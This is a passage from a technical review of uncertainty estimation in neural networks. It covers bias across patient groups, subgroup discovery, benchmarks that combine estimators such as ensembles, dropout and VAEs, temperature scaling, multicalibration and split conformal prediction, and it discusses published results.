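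Other medical studies have found similar exceptions. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) trained networks to predict patients' age, sex and race from tissue slides. Their AUROC was lower for the largest age groups than for the rarer youngest and oldest groups. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) cites a test that found no significant difference in performance between the sexes for a commercial skin cancer network trained mostly on men.

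Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the effect of rarity directly by removing some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data but keeping it in the test set. In a separate experiment, they left the group in and changed some of its positive labels to negative, to imitate biased record-keeping. They then measured the gap between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups in the share of positive cases the model found. The table shows four of their eight comparisons.

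| Task and disadvantaged group | Original gap | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Employment, ethnic minorities | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Chest disease, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin disease, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons. For income, changing a fifth of the positive labels did as much damage as removing every woman. These results are strong evidence that rarity alone predicts unequal treatment poorly, but not that rarity is harmless. Five of the seven datasets are tables of facts about people or communities, where a rule learned from one group may work well for another, but a photograph of a face changes more directly with skin tone and lighting.

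Ceccon and colleagues also warn that adding examples of a group can hurt that group if the labels are biased, though their evidence for this is weaker. When a fifth of the positive labels were changed, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation.

A model can also perform worse on one group when its training data is balanced. *Are generative models fair?* trained VAEs on 1,668 photographs of skin conditions, with only light skin, only dark skin or half of each. The VAEs reconstructed new photographs of a skin tone more accurately when they had trained on more examples of it. But even with equal numbers, the VAE reconstructed dark skin less accurately than light skin, perhaps because the two groups had different diseases. A density estimate based on skin tone would not have revealed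 this gap, and neither did the spread of the VAE's latent features, which was about the same for both groups.

Density estimates do not use the labels, so they cannot reveal the kind of fault that Ceccon and colleagues introduced. They also do not account for how people use the system. A face detector that worked equally well on everyone could still support mass surveillance, and Buolamwini, whom MuckRock quotes, argues that police and other customers can abuse face analysis "regardless of accuracy".

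### Finding weak groups without group labels

Comparing error rates across groups is a direct way to find those for which a model performs poorly, but this usually requires knowing who belongs to which group. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% on age groups.

Methods for *subgroup discovery* look for groups in the data instead. *AIA²* (2026) forms groups using both inputs and predictions, because grouping by inputs alone ignores how the model behaves and grouping by predictions alone mixes unrelated inputs. Bissoto and colleagues also use both. They combined image features from CLIP, a general model of pictures and text, with the heart classifier's predictions, then fitted a mixture of normal distributions that divided the 22,281 test images into 15 groups.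 Their method needs diagnoses only to measure each group's accuracy.

Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex and type of image. Accuracy differed significantly from that on the remaining images for 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded ones.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of subgroup discovery. In the group with an accuracy of 0.61, the classifier had predicted an enlarged heart in nearly every image, and 61% of the patients had one. Because the method groups images partly by the classifier's predictions, it can produce such a group without finding any hidden type of patient. The 0.61 group was also the only one, discovered or recorded, with a significantly different AUROC.

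A test with known groups gives better evidence that the method can work. Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, both or neither to X-rays, and linked these marks to the diagnosis in the training data. The method recovered all four combinations without any information about the marks. However, the researchers designed the marks to have a strong effect, so real differences may be harder to find.

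On the real X-rays, one of the weakest groups contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier to reduce its error on the worst group, using membership of this group as the label. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% for patients with pacemakers. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the standard error of each figure is about 3 percentage points, and the gain could be due to chance.

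Some discovered groups have no obvious explanation. Two groups with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier found. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that such groups can be "clinically opaque", which makes it hard to decide what data to collect or how to retrain the model.

A hospital can act on a classifier's poor performance in a group before it knows the cause. In one group, associated with men with a high body mass index, the classifier found only about 10% of enlarged hearts (±10 percentage points). Bissoto and colleagues recommend that doctors assess such patients themselves, although withholding automatic predictions can widen the gaps between groups.

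## How well single and combined estimators perform

A developer can combine several of these estimators, and Lolla and colleagues present this as a way to gain "greater accuracy, robustness, and efficiency". Their results only partly support this. Two estimators together often did no better than the better one alone, and a plain ensemble, which Capsa can also build, usually did at least as well as any combination.

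### Eight small regression datasets

The first test used eight small datasets associated with the University of California, Irvine (UCI), whose public repository researchers have long used to compare regression methods. In each, a network predicts one number from a few measurements, such as the strength of concrete from its ingredients. The table gives the NLL (lower is better) for three single estimators and one combination. The last column compares the combination's training time with the ensemble's.

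| Dataset | Dropout | VAE | VAE + dropout | Ensemble | Combination's training time (% of ensemble's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.282 | 2.497 | 2.292 | 2.253 | 68 |
| Power plant | 2.892 | 2.964 | 2.891 | 2.841 | 68 |
| Yacht | 2.399 | 2.637 | 2.081 | 1.035 | 68 |
| Concrete | 3.427 | 3.361 | 3.396 | 3.139 | 58 |
| Naval | 1.453 | −2.482 | −2.305 | −3.542 | 61 |
| Energy | 2.120 | 1.999 | 2.027 | 1.395 | 53 |
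| Kin8nm | −0.972 | −0.913 | −1.000 | −1.260 | 53 |
| Protein | 4.452 | 3.345 | 3.156 | 2.723 | 67 |

Ensembles had the lowest NLL on all eight datasets, but the combination trained faster than ensembles on every one. The combination's NLL was only 0.039 higher than the ensemble's on the Boston house prices, but 1.046 higher on the yacht data. On the yacht data, the ensemble therefore typically gave the true value a probability density about 2.8 times (e^1.046) as high as the combination did.

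Lolla and colleagues write that adding dropout to the VAE reduced the NLL "drastically for most datasets". The NLL fell on five of the eight datasets, by between 0.07 and 0.56, and rose on the other three. The combination looks better when compared with dropout alone. It beat dropout on seven datasets, though by only 0.001 on the power plant data.

The harder comparison is with the better of the two parts, because a developer who has both can simply use that one. The combination beat both of its parts on four datasets, including the power plant data. Its typical error was between those of the two parts on five datasets, lower than both on Boston and higher than both on the yacht data. On the naval data, every method's error rounds to zero.

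It is also unclear what the VAE's NLL measures. NLL requires a variance for the output, such as concrete strength, but a VAE's reconstruction error is in the units of the inputs. The paper does not explain how it converts one into the other, and a poor conversion would give a useful VAE score a bad NLL.

### A cubic curve printed as a straight line

Lolla and colleagues also tested combinations on an artificial curve. They trained on noisy data with inputs between −4 and 4 and tested between −6 and 6, so the outer parts of the test range had no training data. They call the dataset cubic but print its formula as y = x + ε, a straight line plus noise. This is probably a misprint, because the Capsa exercise in MIT Introduction to Deep Learning's *Laboratory 3* (2023) uses the same two ranges with y = x³/6 plus noise.

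The difference matters because a ReLU network extrapolates in straight lines. If the data followed a line, the network could be right at x = 6, and high uncertainty there would be a false alarm. On the cubic curve, a network that continued along the slope at x = 4 would predict 26.7 at x = 6 instead of the true value of 36, so high uncertainty would be appropriate.

The plots show that combining an epistemic estimator with a variance output gave a single score that rose both in the noisy region and where there were no data. This is convenient if the system only has to decide whether to answer, but less useful to someone deciding what to fix, because the score does not distinguish noise from missing data. The paper gives no numbers for this test.

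### Depth in rooms and on roads

Capsa's largest test was estimating depth from photographs. The network was a U-Net, which shrinks an image to a compact set of features and then expands them into an output for every pixel. Lolla and colleagues trained it on about 27,000 pictures of indoor scenes from the NYU Depth V2 dataset. They averaged the uncertainty over each image and checked whether it was higher for outdoor driving scenes than for new indoor ones.

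| Estimator | Test loss | OOD AUROC | Wrongly ordered pairs per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.0027 | 0.8855 | 1,145 |
| Dropout | 0.0027 | 0.9986 | 14 |
| Ensemble | 0.0023 | 0.9989 | 11 |
| Predicted variance | 0.0036 | 0.9798 | 202 |
| Dropout + variance | 0.0027 | 0.9986 | 14 |
| VAE + dropout | 0.0027 | 0.9988 | 12 |
| VAE + variance | 0.0034 | 0.9823 | 177 |

The last column restates the AUROC as the number of pairs, out of 10,000, in which the indoor picture would get a higher score than the outdoor one.

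The VAE with dropout came second to the ensemble on AUROC, although Lolla and colleagues write in the caption that it "outperforms all other epistemic methods". Its AUROC lead over dropout alone was 0.0002, while results varied by about 0.002 between runs. Its NLL was 0.0932, while at least one single epistemic method scored 0.0613 or lower, which is better. The ensemble also predicted depth best, with a loss about 15% below the original network's.

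Each of the three combinations did about as well as the better of its two estimators. The VAE performed poorly alone and much better with dropout, but adding the decoder to a model that already used dropout barely improved the results.

The test was too easy to reveal much more. Outdoor pictures contain sky, daylight and long distances that indoor pictures lack, so they are far OOD. Even the variance output, which is meant to measure noise, separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.98. When several methods score above 0.998, the remaining differences depend on a few pictures. A test with data closer to the training set, such as a kind of room missing from it, would show larger differences between the methods.

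Some individual pictures are more informative. The predicted variance was highest along the edges of objects, where the depth sensor's readings are noisy, and also high over a patch near one person's shoulder where the recorded depth was wrong. The uncertainty from dropout and ensembles roughly followed the pixels the network got wrong. But these are selected examples, and the paper does not measure how often the pattern holds.

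### Pictures altered on purpose

Lolla and colleagues then tested *adversarial* perturbations, small changes to an image that someone calculates in order to make the network fail. A typical attack looks for a change δ that maximises the loss while altering no pixel by more than ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. As ε rose, the depth predictions got worse, the estimated uncertainty for the altered pictures rose, and the AUROC for telling them from unaltered ones improved. The paper uses ε to move a familiar picture gradually out of distribution, which is a sensible way to study how an estimator responds.

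It is weaker evidence of protection against an attacker. The paper names neither the attack nor what it targeted, so it is not clear whether the perturbation was designed to fool the uncertainty estimate as well as the prediction. An attacker who knew about the estimate R could maximise

L(f(x + δ), y) − c R(x + δ)

where c controls how much weight the attacker puts on avoiding detection. Every step that raised R would then count against the attack. If the researchers attacked only the prediction, they tested the estimator against someone who was not trying to hide. The attacker would also choose the smallest ε that did enough damage, and small perturbations are where the two sets of pictures overlap most.

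### A vision transformer and street scenes

Two benchmarks from other research groups show more clearly how the estimators compare. Neither includes Capsa, but both test several of the methods it automates. Lafage and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet and compared a single model with an ensemble of three.

When the single model answered only for the 80% of pictures where its confidence was highest, its error rate was 9.8%, compared with 8.5% for the ensemble. If a 5% error rate were acceptable, the single model could answer for 64% of the pictures and the ensemble for 68%.

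Most of this gain came from making fewer errors rather than detecting them better. Out of every 100 pictures, the single model misclassified 19.3, and its 20 most uncertain pictures contained 11.5 of those errors, or 59%. The ensemble misclassified 17.8, and its 20 most uncertain pictures contained 11.0 of those errors, or 62%. For OOD detection, the ensemble raised the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.921 on far inputs and from 0.780 to 0.788 on near ones.

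*Test-time augmentation* averages a model's predictions over several altered copies of the same picture. In this benchmark it reduced accuracy from 80.7% to 75.1%. It also ranked the answers by risk so poorly that withholding the riskiest fifth raised the error rate slightly, from 24.9% to 25.4%. Results this poor suggest a problem with the set-up rather than with the method.

The second task was to label every pixel in street images. Lafage and colleagues used 3,420 training images, ten runs for dropout, and four members for each kind of ensemble. The third column below gives the error rate when the network answers for 80% of the pixels. The last column gives the share of familiar cases that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

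| Method | Pixels right (%) | Error at 80% answered (%) | OOD AUROC | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 93.6 | 1.20 | 0.813 | 57.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.6 | 1.72 | 0.832 | 49.3 |
| MIMO | 93.2 | 1.37 | 0.801 | 59.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | 92.1 | 2.12 | 0.834 | 48.0 |
| Masksembles | 92.9 | 1.59 | 0.833 | 48.4 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 93.7 | 1.19 | 0.826 | 53.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.3 | 0.93 | 0.840 | 51.4 |

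Compared with the single network, dropout was worse at selective prediction and better at OOD detection. Selective prediction got worse partly because accuracy fell by one percentage point, but dropout also ranked pixels by uncertainty less well. The least certain fifth of the pixels contained about 81% of its errors, compared with about 85% for the single network. The trade-off was sharper for BatchEnsemble, which had the worst selective prediction of all the estimators and the fewest false alarms in OOD detection. Choosing an estimator by OOD results alone could therefore lead to more undetected errors on ordinary streets.

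The deep ensemble performed best on selective prediction and AUROC, but its false alarm rate was 51%, and no method got below 48%. At that setting, a car that slowed down whenever the detector fired would slow down for about half of all familiar inputs.

### Twenty-three methods on ImageNet

Hofman and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons with their package probly. Using a pretrained ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet, they compared 23 methods with the ordinary network. They ranked pictures by total uncertainty for selective prediction and by epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection, and repeated everything three times. The selective prediction score is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. The table shows about half of the methods.

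| Method | Selective prediction | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Variational network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
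| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal variational ensemble | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 |

Only six of the 23 methods beat the single network at selective prediction, and the best, the deep ensemble, beat it by 0.008. The ensemble's lead was larger on far-OOD inputs, at 0.041, but almost zero on near-OOD inputs. Its ten members all started from the same pretrained weights, which may have limited how much their predictions differed. An ensemble-based method took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 3 hours for a single network.

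The evidential network and the posterior network both did worse than the single network on all three measures. The posterior network is a variant of the evidential network that sets the evidence for each class from the density of training examples with similar features. Its AUROC on near-OOD pictures was barely better than guessing.

The *credal wrapper* uses the same trained networks as the deep ensemble and differs only in how it processes their outputs. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member assigns, and treats every distribution within those limits as plausible. Its epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among these distributions.

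If nine networks give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.6, the mutual information, which averages over the members, is only 0.04 bits. The credal limits are 0.6 and 0.9, with entropies of 0.97 and 0.47 bits, so the credal score is 0.50 bits. A single outlying network is enough to raise the credal score. This sensitivity appears to help with unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, the wrapper increased the ensemble's far-OOD AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952 without further training. On ImageNet, the gain was smaller and selective prediction was slightly worse.

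Hofman and colleagues found no single best method. They recommend deep ensembles to users who need good results on every task, and DDU, which needs only one network, to users who want to use less computation. Their tables support the advice about ensembles. DDU is a riskier choice because, although it did well on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on near-OOD ImageNet images was almost 0.1 below that of the ordinary network it is meant to improve.

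### The formula matters as well as the method

Hofman and colleagues tested how much an uncertainty score depends on the formula used to compute it from a spread of predictions. They kept the trained models fixed and replaced entropy with the Brier score or with the *zero-one* loss, which counts only whether the top answer is right. The epistemic part of the zero-one version is zero whenever all the members choose the same class. In the example with nine networks at 0.9 and one at 0.6, every network's top answer is "yes", so the epistemic score is zero even though their probabilities differ.

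The choice of score had a large effect on OOD detection. On NINCO, a near-OOD set, a deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.849 with entropy, 0.787 with the Brier version and 0.780 with the zero-one version. Dropout had an AUROC of 0.840 with entropy, so comparing it with an ensemble that used the Brier or zero-one version could make dropout look clearly better.

Hofman and colleagues describe the three formulas as nearly interchangeable for selective prediction, which holds for most methods but not for the sub-ensemble on ImageNet. The area under its error curve (lower is better) fell from 9.80 with entropy to 7.52 with the zero-one version, moving it from well behind dropout to slightly ahead. Some of the gaps between methods in the larger table may likewise come from the formula each method's inventors chose.

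### Choosing what to label next

In *active learning*, a developer trains a network on a few labelled examples, pays to label the inputs that look most useful, and trains again. Epistemic uncertainty should be more useful here than in other tasks, because it is by definition the part of uncertainty that more data can reduce.

Hofman and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, one describing 20,000 printed or written capital letters and the other containing a million artificial examples in five classes. On the letters, the developer starts with 1,000 labels and adds 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. On the artificial data, the developer starts with 100 labels and adds 100 more in each of fifteen rounds. The score is the average test accuracy over all rounds.

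The simplest competitor is *margin sampling*, which needs only one ordinary network. It picks the inputs whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities.

| Method and how it chooses | Letters | Artificial data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Dropout, epistemic | 0.962 | 0.655 | 0.817 |
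| Dropout, total | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.817 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Evidential network, epistemic | 0.177 | 0.606 | 0.622 |

On the artificial data, labeling the examples on which the ensemble's members disagreed gave worse results than labeling random examples for an ordinary network. The ensemble may also predict less well with so few examples, so it is fairer to compare two ways of selecting examples within the same method. Selecting by total rather than epistemic uncertainty raised the ensemble's score from 0.783 to 0.857 and dropout's from 0.655 to 0.822.

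Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between two classes, and that labels there help the network place the boundary. They also allow that epistemic uncertainty may be the right guide in principle, but that current estimates of it are too poor to use.

They write that no method beat margin sampling on either tabular dataset and that most lost even to random choice. Their detailed results show this for the artificial data but not for the letters, where dropout was slightly ahead of margin sampling and most methods beat random choice. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble was well ahead, mainly because it predicts better. Even with examples chosen at random for labelling, it matched a single network with margin sampling. The ranking of the methods thus changed with the dataset, so success on one dataset would be weak grounds for using epistemic scores to decide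 how to spend a labelling budget.

### When a combination helps

Two scores together give more information than one only if their errors differ. Suppose a developer averages two scores, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On each score, unfamiliar inputs have a higher average, and the separation is that difference in standard deviations.

| Separation of each score | Correlation between them | AUROC of each alone | AUROC of the average |
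|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 0.86 and 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.86 and 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 0.98 and 0.76 | 0.98 |

Combining two equally good, unrelated scores works much better than using either alone. If the scores usually rise and fall together, the second adds almost nothing. When one score is much stronger, averaging them equally doesn't help and can slightly hurt (in the last row, the AUROC drops from 0.983 to 0.977). The third row resembles Capsa's depth test, in which a strong dropout score was combined with a weak VAE score. A better weighting could have raised the result to 0.987 in this example, but the developer would need some unfamiliar inputs to find the weights.

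The scores must also be on a common scale. Suppose a picture has a dropout variance of 0.004, higher than for 99% of familiar pictures, and a rebuilding error of 0.03, which is about average. Their sum is 0.034, most of it from the rebuilding error, so the sum hides the unusually high variance. One remedy is to replace each score with the share of held-out familiar pictures that score lower. The two values become 0.99 and 0.50, and the dropout variance then makes up most of the sum.

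Another approach is to raise an alarm when either score passes its own threshold. If each detector catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs, the pair catches 96% when their misses are independent, but only 80% when they miss the same inputs. Two detectors that each falsely flag 5% of familiar inputs will together flag up to 10%, so the fair comparison is with a single detector whose threshold also allows 10%.

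Combining a risk estimator with a calibration method can also improve calibration at the expense of OOD detection. When Lafage and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their ensemble, its calibration error fell from 0.03 to 0.01, but its far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.912. Temperature scaling leaves the top answer for each picture unchanged, but it can change how the pictures rank by confidence. Suppose one picture has a single rival class scoring 1 point below the top class, and another has four rivals, each 2 points below. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.65. If the scaling doubles all the scores, these probabilities become 0.88 and 0.93, so the second picture now ranks higher.

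It is hard to predict whether temperature scaling will help or hurt. In Hofman and colleagues' tests, it improved OOD detection but worsened selective prediction for the single ResNet-50. For the vision transformer, it worsened OOD detection and very slightly improved selective prediction.

The case for combining estimators is strongest when the second one adds little training time. On the UCI datasets, adding dropout to a VAE increased training time by at most 13%. Adding a VAE to dropout increased it by 32% to 81%, because of the extra decoder.

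Ensemble members that share too much of a network can make predictions too similar to reveal uncertainty. A *sub-ensemble* trains ten separate last layers on one shared set of features, which takes far less compute than training ten networks. In Hofman and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for far-OOD pictures was 0.498, no better than guessing, while a full ensemble reached 0.928. If the shared features already represent an unfamiliar picture like a familiar one, the last layers have no basis for making different predictions. Capsa's shared backbone avoids this problem when the added parts do different jobs, such as rebuilding the input and predicting a variance.

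The evidence for combining whole networks is stronger. Hofman and colleagues built an ensemble of ten variational networks, each with a different prior, and scored it with credal sets. On ImageNet, its far-OOD AUROC was 0.823, compared with 0.778 for one variational network. But ten ordinary networks with a credal score reached 0.828, so the gain seems to come from having ten networks, and the variational networks' distributions over weights seem to have added little.

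A combination therefore needs to outperform both the better of its component estimators and an ensemble that takes the same time to train. Capsa's UCI tests include only the first comparison. The ensembles in those tests took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long to train as the VAE with dropout, and Lolla and colleagues did not test a smaller ensemble that would have taken the same time.

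## Calibration and conformal prediction

Most of the comparisons so far used risk estimates only to rank cases, but estimates that rank cases well can still misstate how often the model is wrong. Suppose a classifier reads 200 X-rays. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.99 and gets 90 right, and it gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80 right. The ranking is correct, because the second group is riskier. But a hospital that tolerates 5 errors per 100 and relies on these confidences would accept both groups and get 10 errors in the first and 20 in the second.

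Developers can correct for this with labelled examples kept out of training. Recalibration adjusts the probabilities to match observed frequencies. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate.

### Temperature scaling

The best-known recalibration method is temperature scaling, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. With a temperature of T, the softmax becomes

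pₖ = exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. A temperature of 5 would undo the earlier fivefold increase in the cat, dog and horse scores and bring the cat's probability back from 0.993 to 0.67.

The developer picks the temperature T with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out examples. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier's higher score exceeds its lower score by 4 on every held-out picture. Its confidence is then 0.98, but only 88% of its answers are right. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the scores, which lowers the confidence to 0.88 and the NLL from 0.50 to 0.37. No other temperature gives a noticeably lower NLL.

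Guo and colleagues tried this on 19 combinations of dataset and network, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 18 of them. The table gives the ECE, in per cent, for five of these combinations. *Matrix scaling* is a more flexible method that multiplies the class scores by a full matrix.

| Dataset and network | Before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
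| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 25.49 |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 21.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | Did not converge |
| Reuters news, averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.58 |

Matrix scaling overfitted on CIFAR-100 because it has 10,100 parameters to fit for 100 classes, and there were only 5,000 held-out images. Temperature scaling has one parameter, so it is less prone to overfitting, but it can only make the whole model more or less confident.

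### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Neural networks in 2017 were mostly overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggest that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, one network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities were overfitting.

Later image models did not follow this pattern. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably those without convolutions, such as vision transformers. The amount of pretraining data did not explain this. One ResNet had the same ECE after temperature scaling, 0.0185, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

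By 2025 the typical error had reversed from overconfidence to underconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer, so the newer model was then better calibrated as well as more accurate.

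Underconfidence also helps explain why the newer models stay well calibrated when pictures change. Distorted pictures usually reduce accuracy more than confidence, which partly cancels the underconfidence. Suppose a model is right on 86% of ordinary pictures with an average confidence of 77%, and on 60% of blurred pictures with an average confidence of 59%. A temperature that raises its average confidence on ordinary pictures to 86% might raise it to 70% on the blurred ones, which would widen the gap on blurred pictures from 1 point to 10.

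*Beyond Overconfidence* measured this effect in EVA, another recent model. At the two strongest levels of distortion, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. The other recalibration methods the paper tested also did worse than no recalibration.

These patterns did not carry over to medical images. After the researchers retrained the models on pictures of skin lesions, the calibration error again rose with the error rate as distortion increased, even for ConvNeXt. A temperature can also fail to transfer between hospitals or laboratories. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a small vision transformer for detecting leukaemia had a fitted temperature of 1.00, which applies no correction, but its ECE on external test images was 0.091.

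*TrustMix* (2026) reports one of the strongest recent results for recalibration under shift. The method fits its correction only on undistorted images. On the most severe distortions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with two networks for each dataset, it had the lowest or joint-lowest ECE. Other methods had better NLL on some combinations of dataset and network. The distortions leave the correct label unchanged, so these results don't show how well the method works on new kinds of object.

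### Errors that the bins hide

A low ECE can be misleading because errors within a bin can cancel, as in the earlier single-bin example. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that binning never overstates the calibration error when test data is unlimited. They also proved that, for any choice of bins, some source of data gives a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an ImageNet test, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02 for a recalibrated network, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

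Test sets are limited, so adding bins leaves fewer predictions in each and can make the calibration estimate less reliable. If a perfectly calibrated model has only ten predictions in each bin, all at a confidence of 0.85, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.09 between confidence and accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much the choice of bins can matter in a comparison of two networks on images of gastrointestinal diseases.

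| Bins | ECE of ResNet-50 | ECE of vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of equal width | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| 15 with equal numbers of predictions | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The transformer looks better calibrated in the first row and worse in the other two. With 4,000 predictions from cross-validation, the two networks were indistinguishable, at 0.021 and 0.023.

Kumar and colleagues address this problem by limiting the number of different probabilities a model can output. The developer fits a smooth correction, such as a temperature, divides its outputs into bins with equal numbers of examples, and replaces each output with the average for its bin. With only 100 possible outputs, for example, an evaluator can check how often the model is right at each one. This loses some detail, because cases in the same bin get the same probability.

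### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for particular groups. Suppose a model gives every diagnosis a confidence of 80%, and half the patients are men and half are women. If it is right for 90% of the men and 70% of the women, it is perfectly calibrated overall. No single temperature can fix the miscalibration within each group, because confidence needs to rise for men and fall for women.

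*Multicalibration* asks for calibration within many groups at once. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) defines the multicalibration error of a model h as

max_c | E[(Y − h(X)) c(X)] |

Here Y is the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, and h(X) is the predicted probability. In the simplest case, c(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and the maximum is over all the groups the developer has listed.

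ECE defined this way can be low even when a small group's predictions are poorly calibrated. If 2% of patients have outcomes that differ from their predicted probabilities by 0.30 on average, they contribute only 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 to the overall ECE. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the worst group's ECE, calculated within that group. However, a small group's ECE is noisy for the same reason that a bin with few predictions is.

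Companies have been slow to adopt multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method from Meta, argues that earlier algorithms required developers to specify the groups by hand, did not scale to large systems, and could worsen other measures of performance, such as log loss.

### A set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, works with any model and gives a guarantee about the next prediction, which even well-tested recalibration does not. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, *split conformal prediction*, step by step.

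The developer keeps n labelled examples out of training and chooses a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly. For a classifier, a simple choice is 1 minus the probability of class y. The developer computes the score of each held-out example with its true label and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For an error rate of α, the cut-off q is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

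where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the system returns every answer that scores q or less:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

With 99 held-out examples and an error rate of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the system returns every class with a probability of at least 0.20.

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Horse | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
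| Clear | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Cat |
| Less clear | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | Cat, dog |
| Blurred | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Cat, dog, horse |

The set grows as the network becomes less certain, so its size is itself a risk estimate.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the 99 held-out examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption.

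If we knew the new example's true label, we could compute its score and would have 100 scores in total. Because every order is equally likely, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

If the new score is among the lowest 90 of the 100, at most 89 of the held-out scores are below it, so it is no higher than the 90th smallest held-out score, which is the cut-off. The system returns every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off, so the set contains the true label. This happens with 90% probability, or slightly more if some scores are tied.

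The proof does not depend on the quality of the network. It does require that the network was not trained on the held-out examples, because training on them would make their scores lower than those of new inputs. The formula uses n + 1 because the proof counts the new example along with the n held-out ones. With eight held-out examples, k would be 9, but there are only eight scores, so the system must return every possible answer to guarantee 90%.

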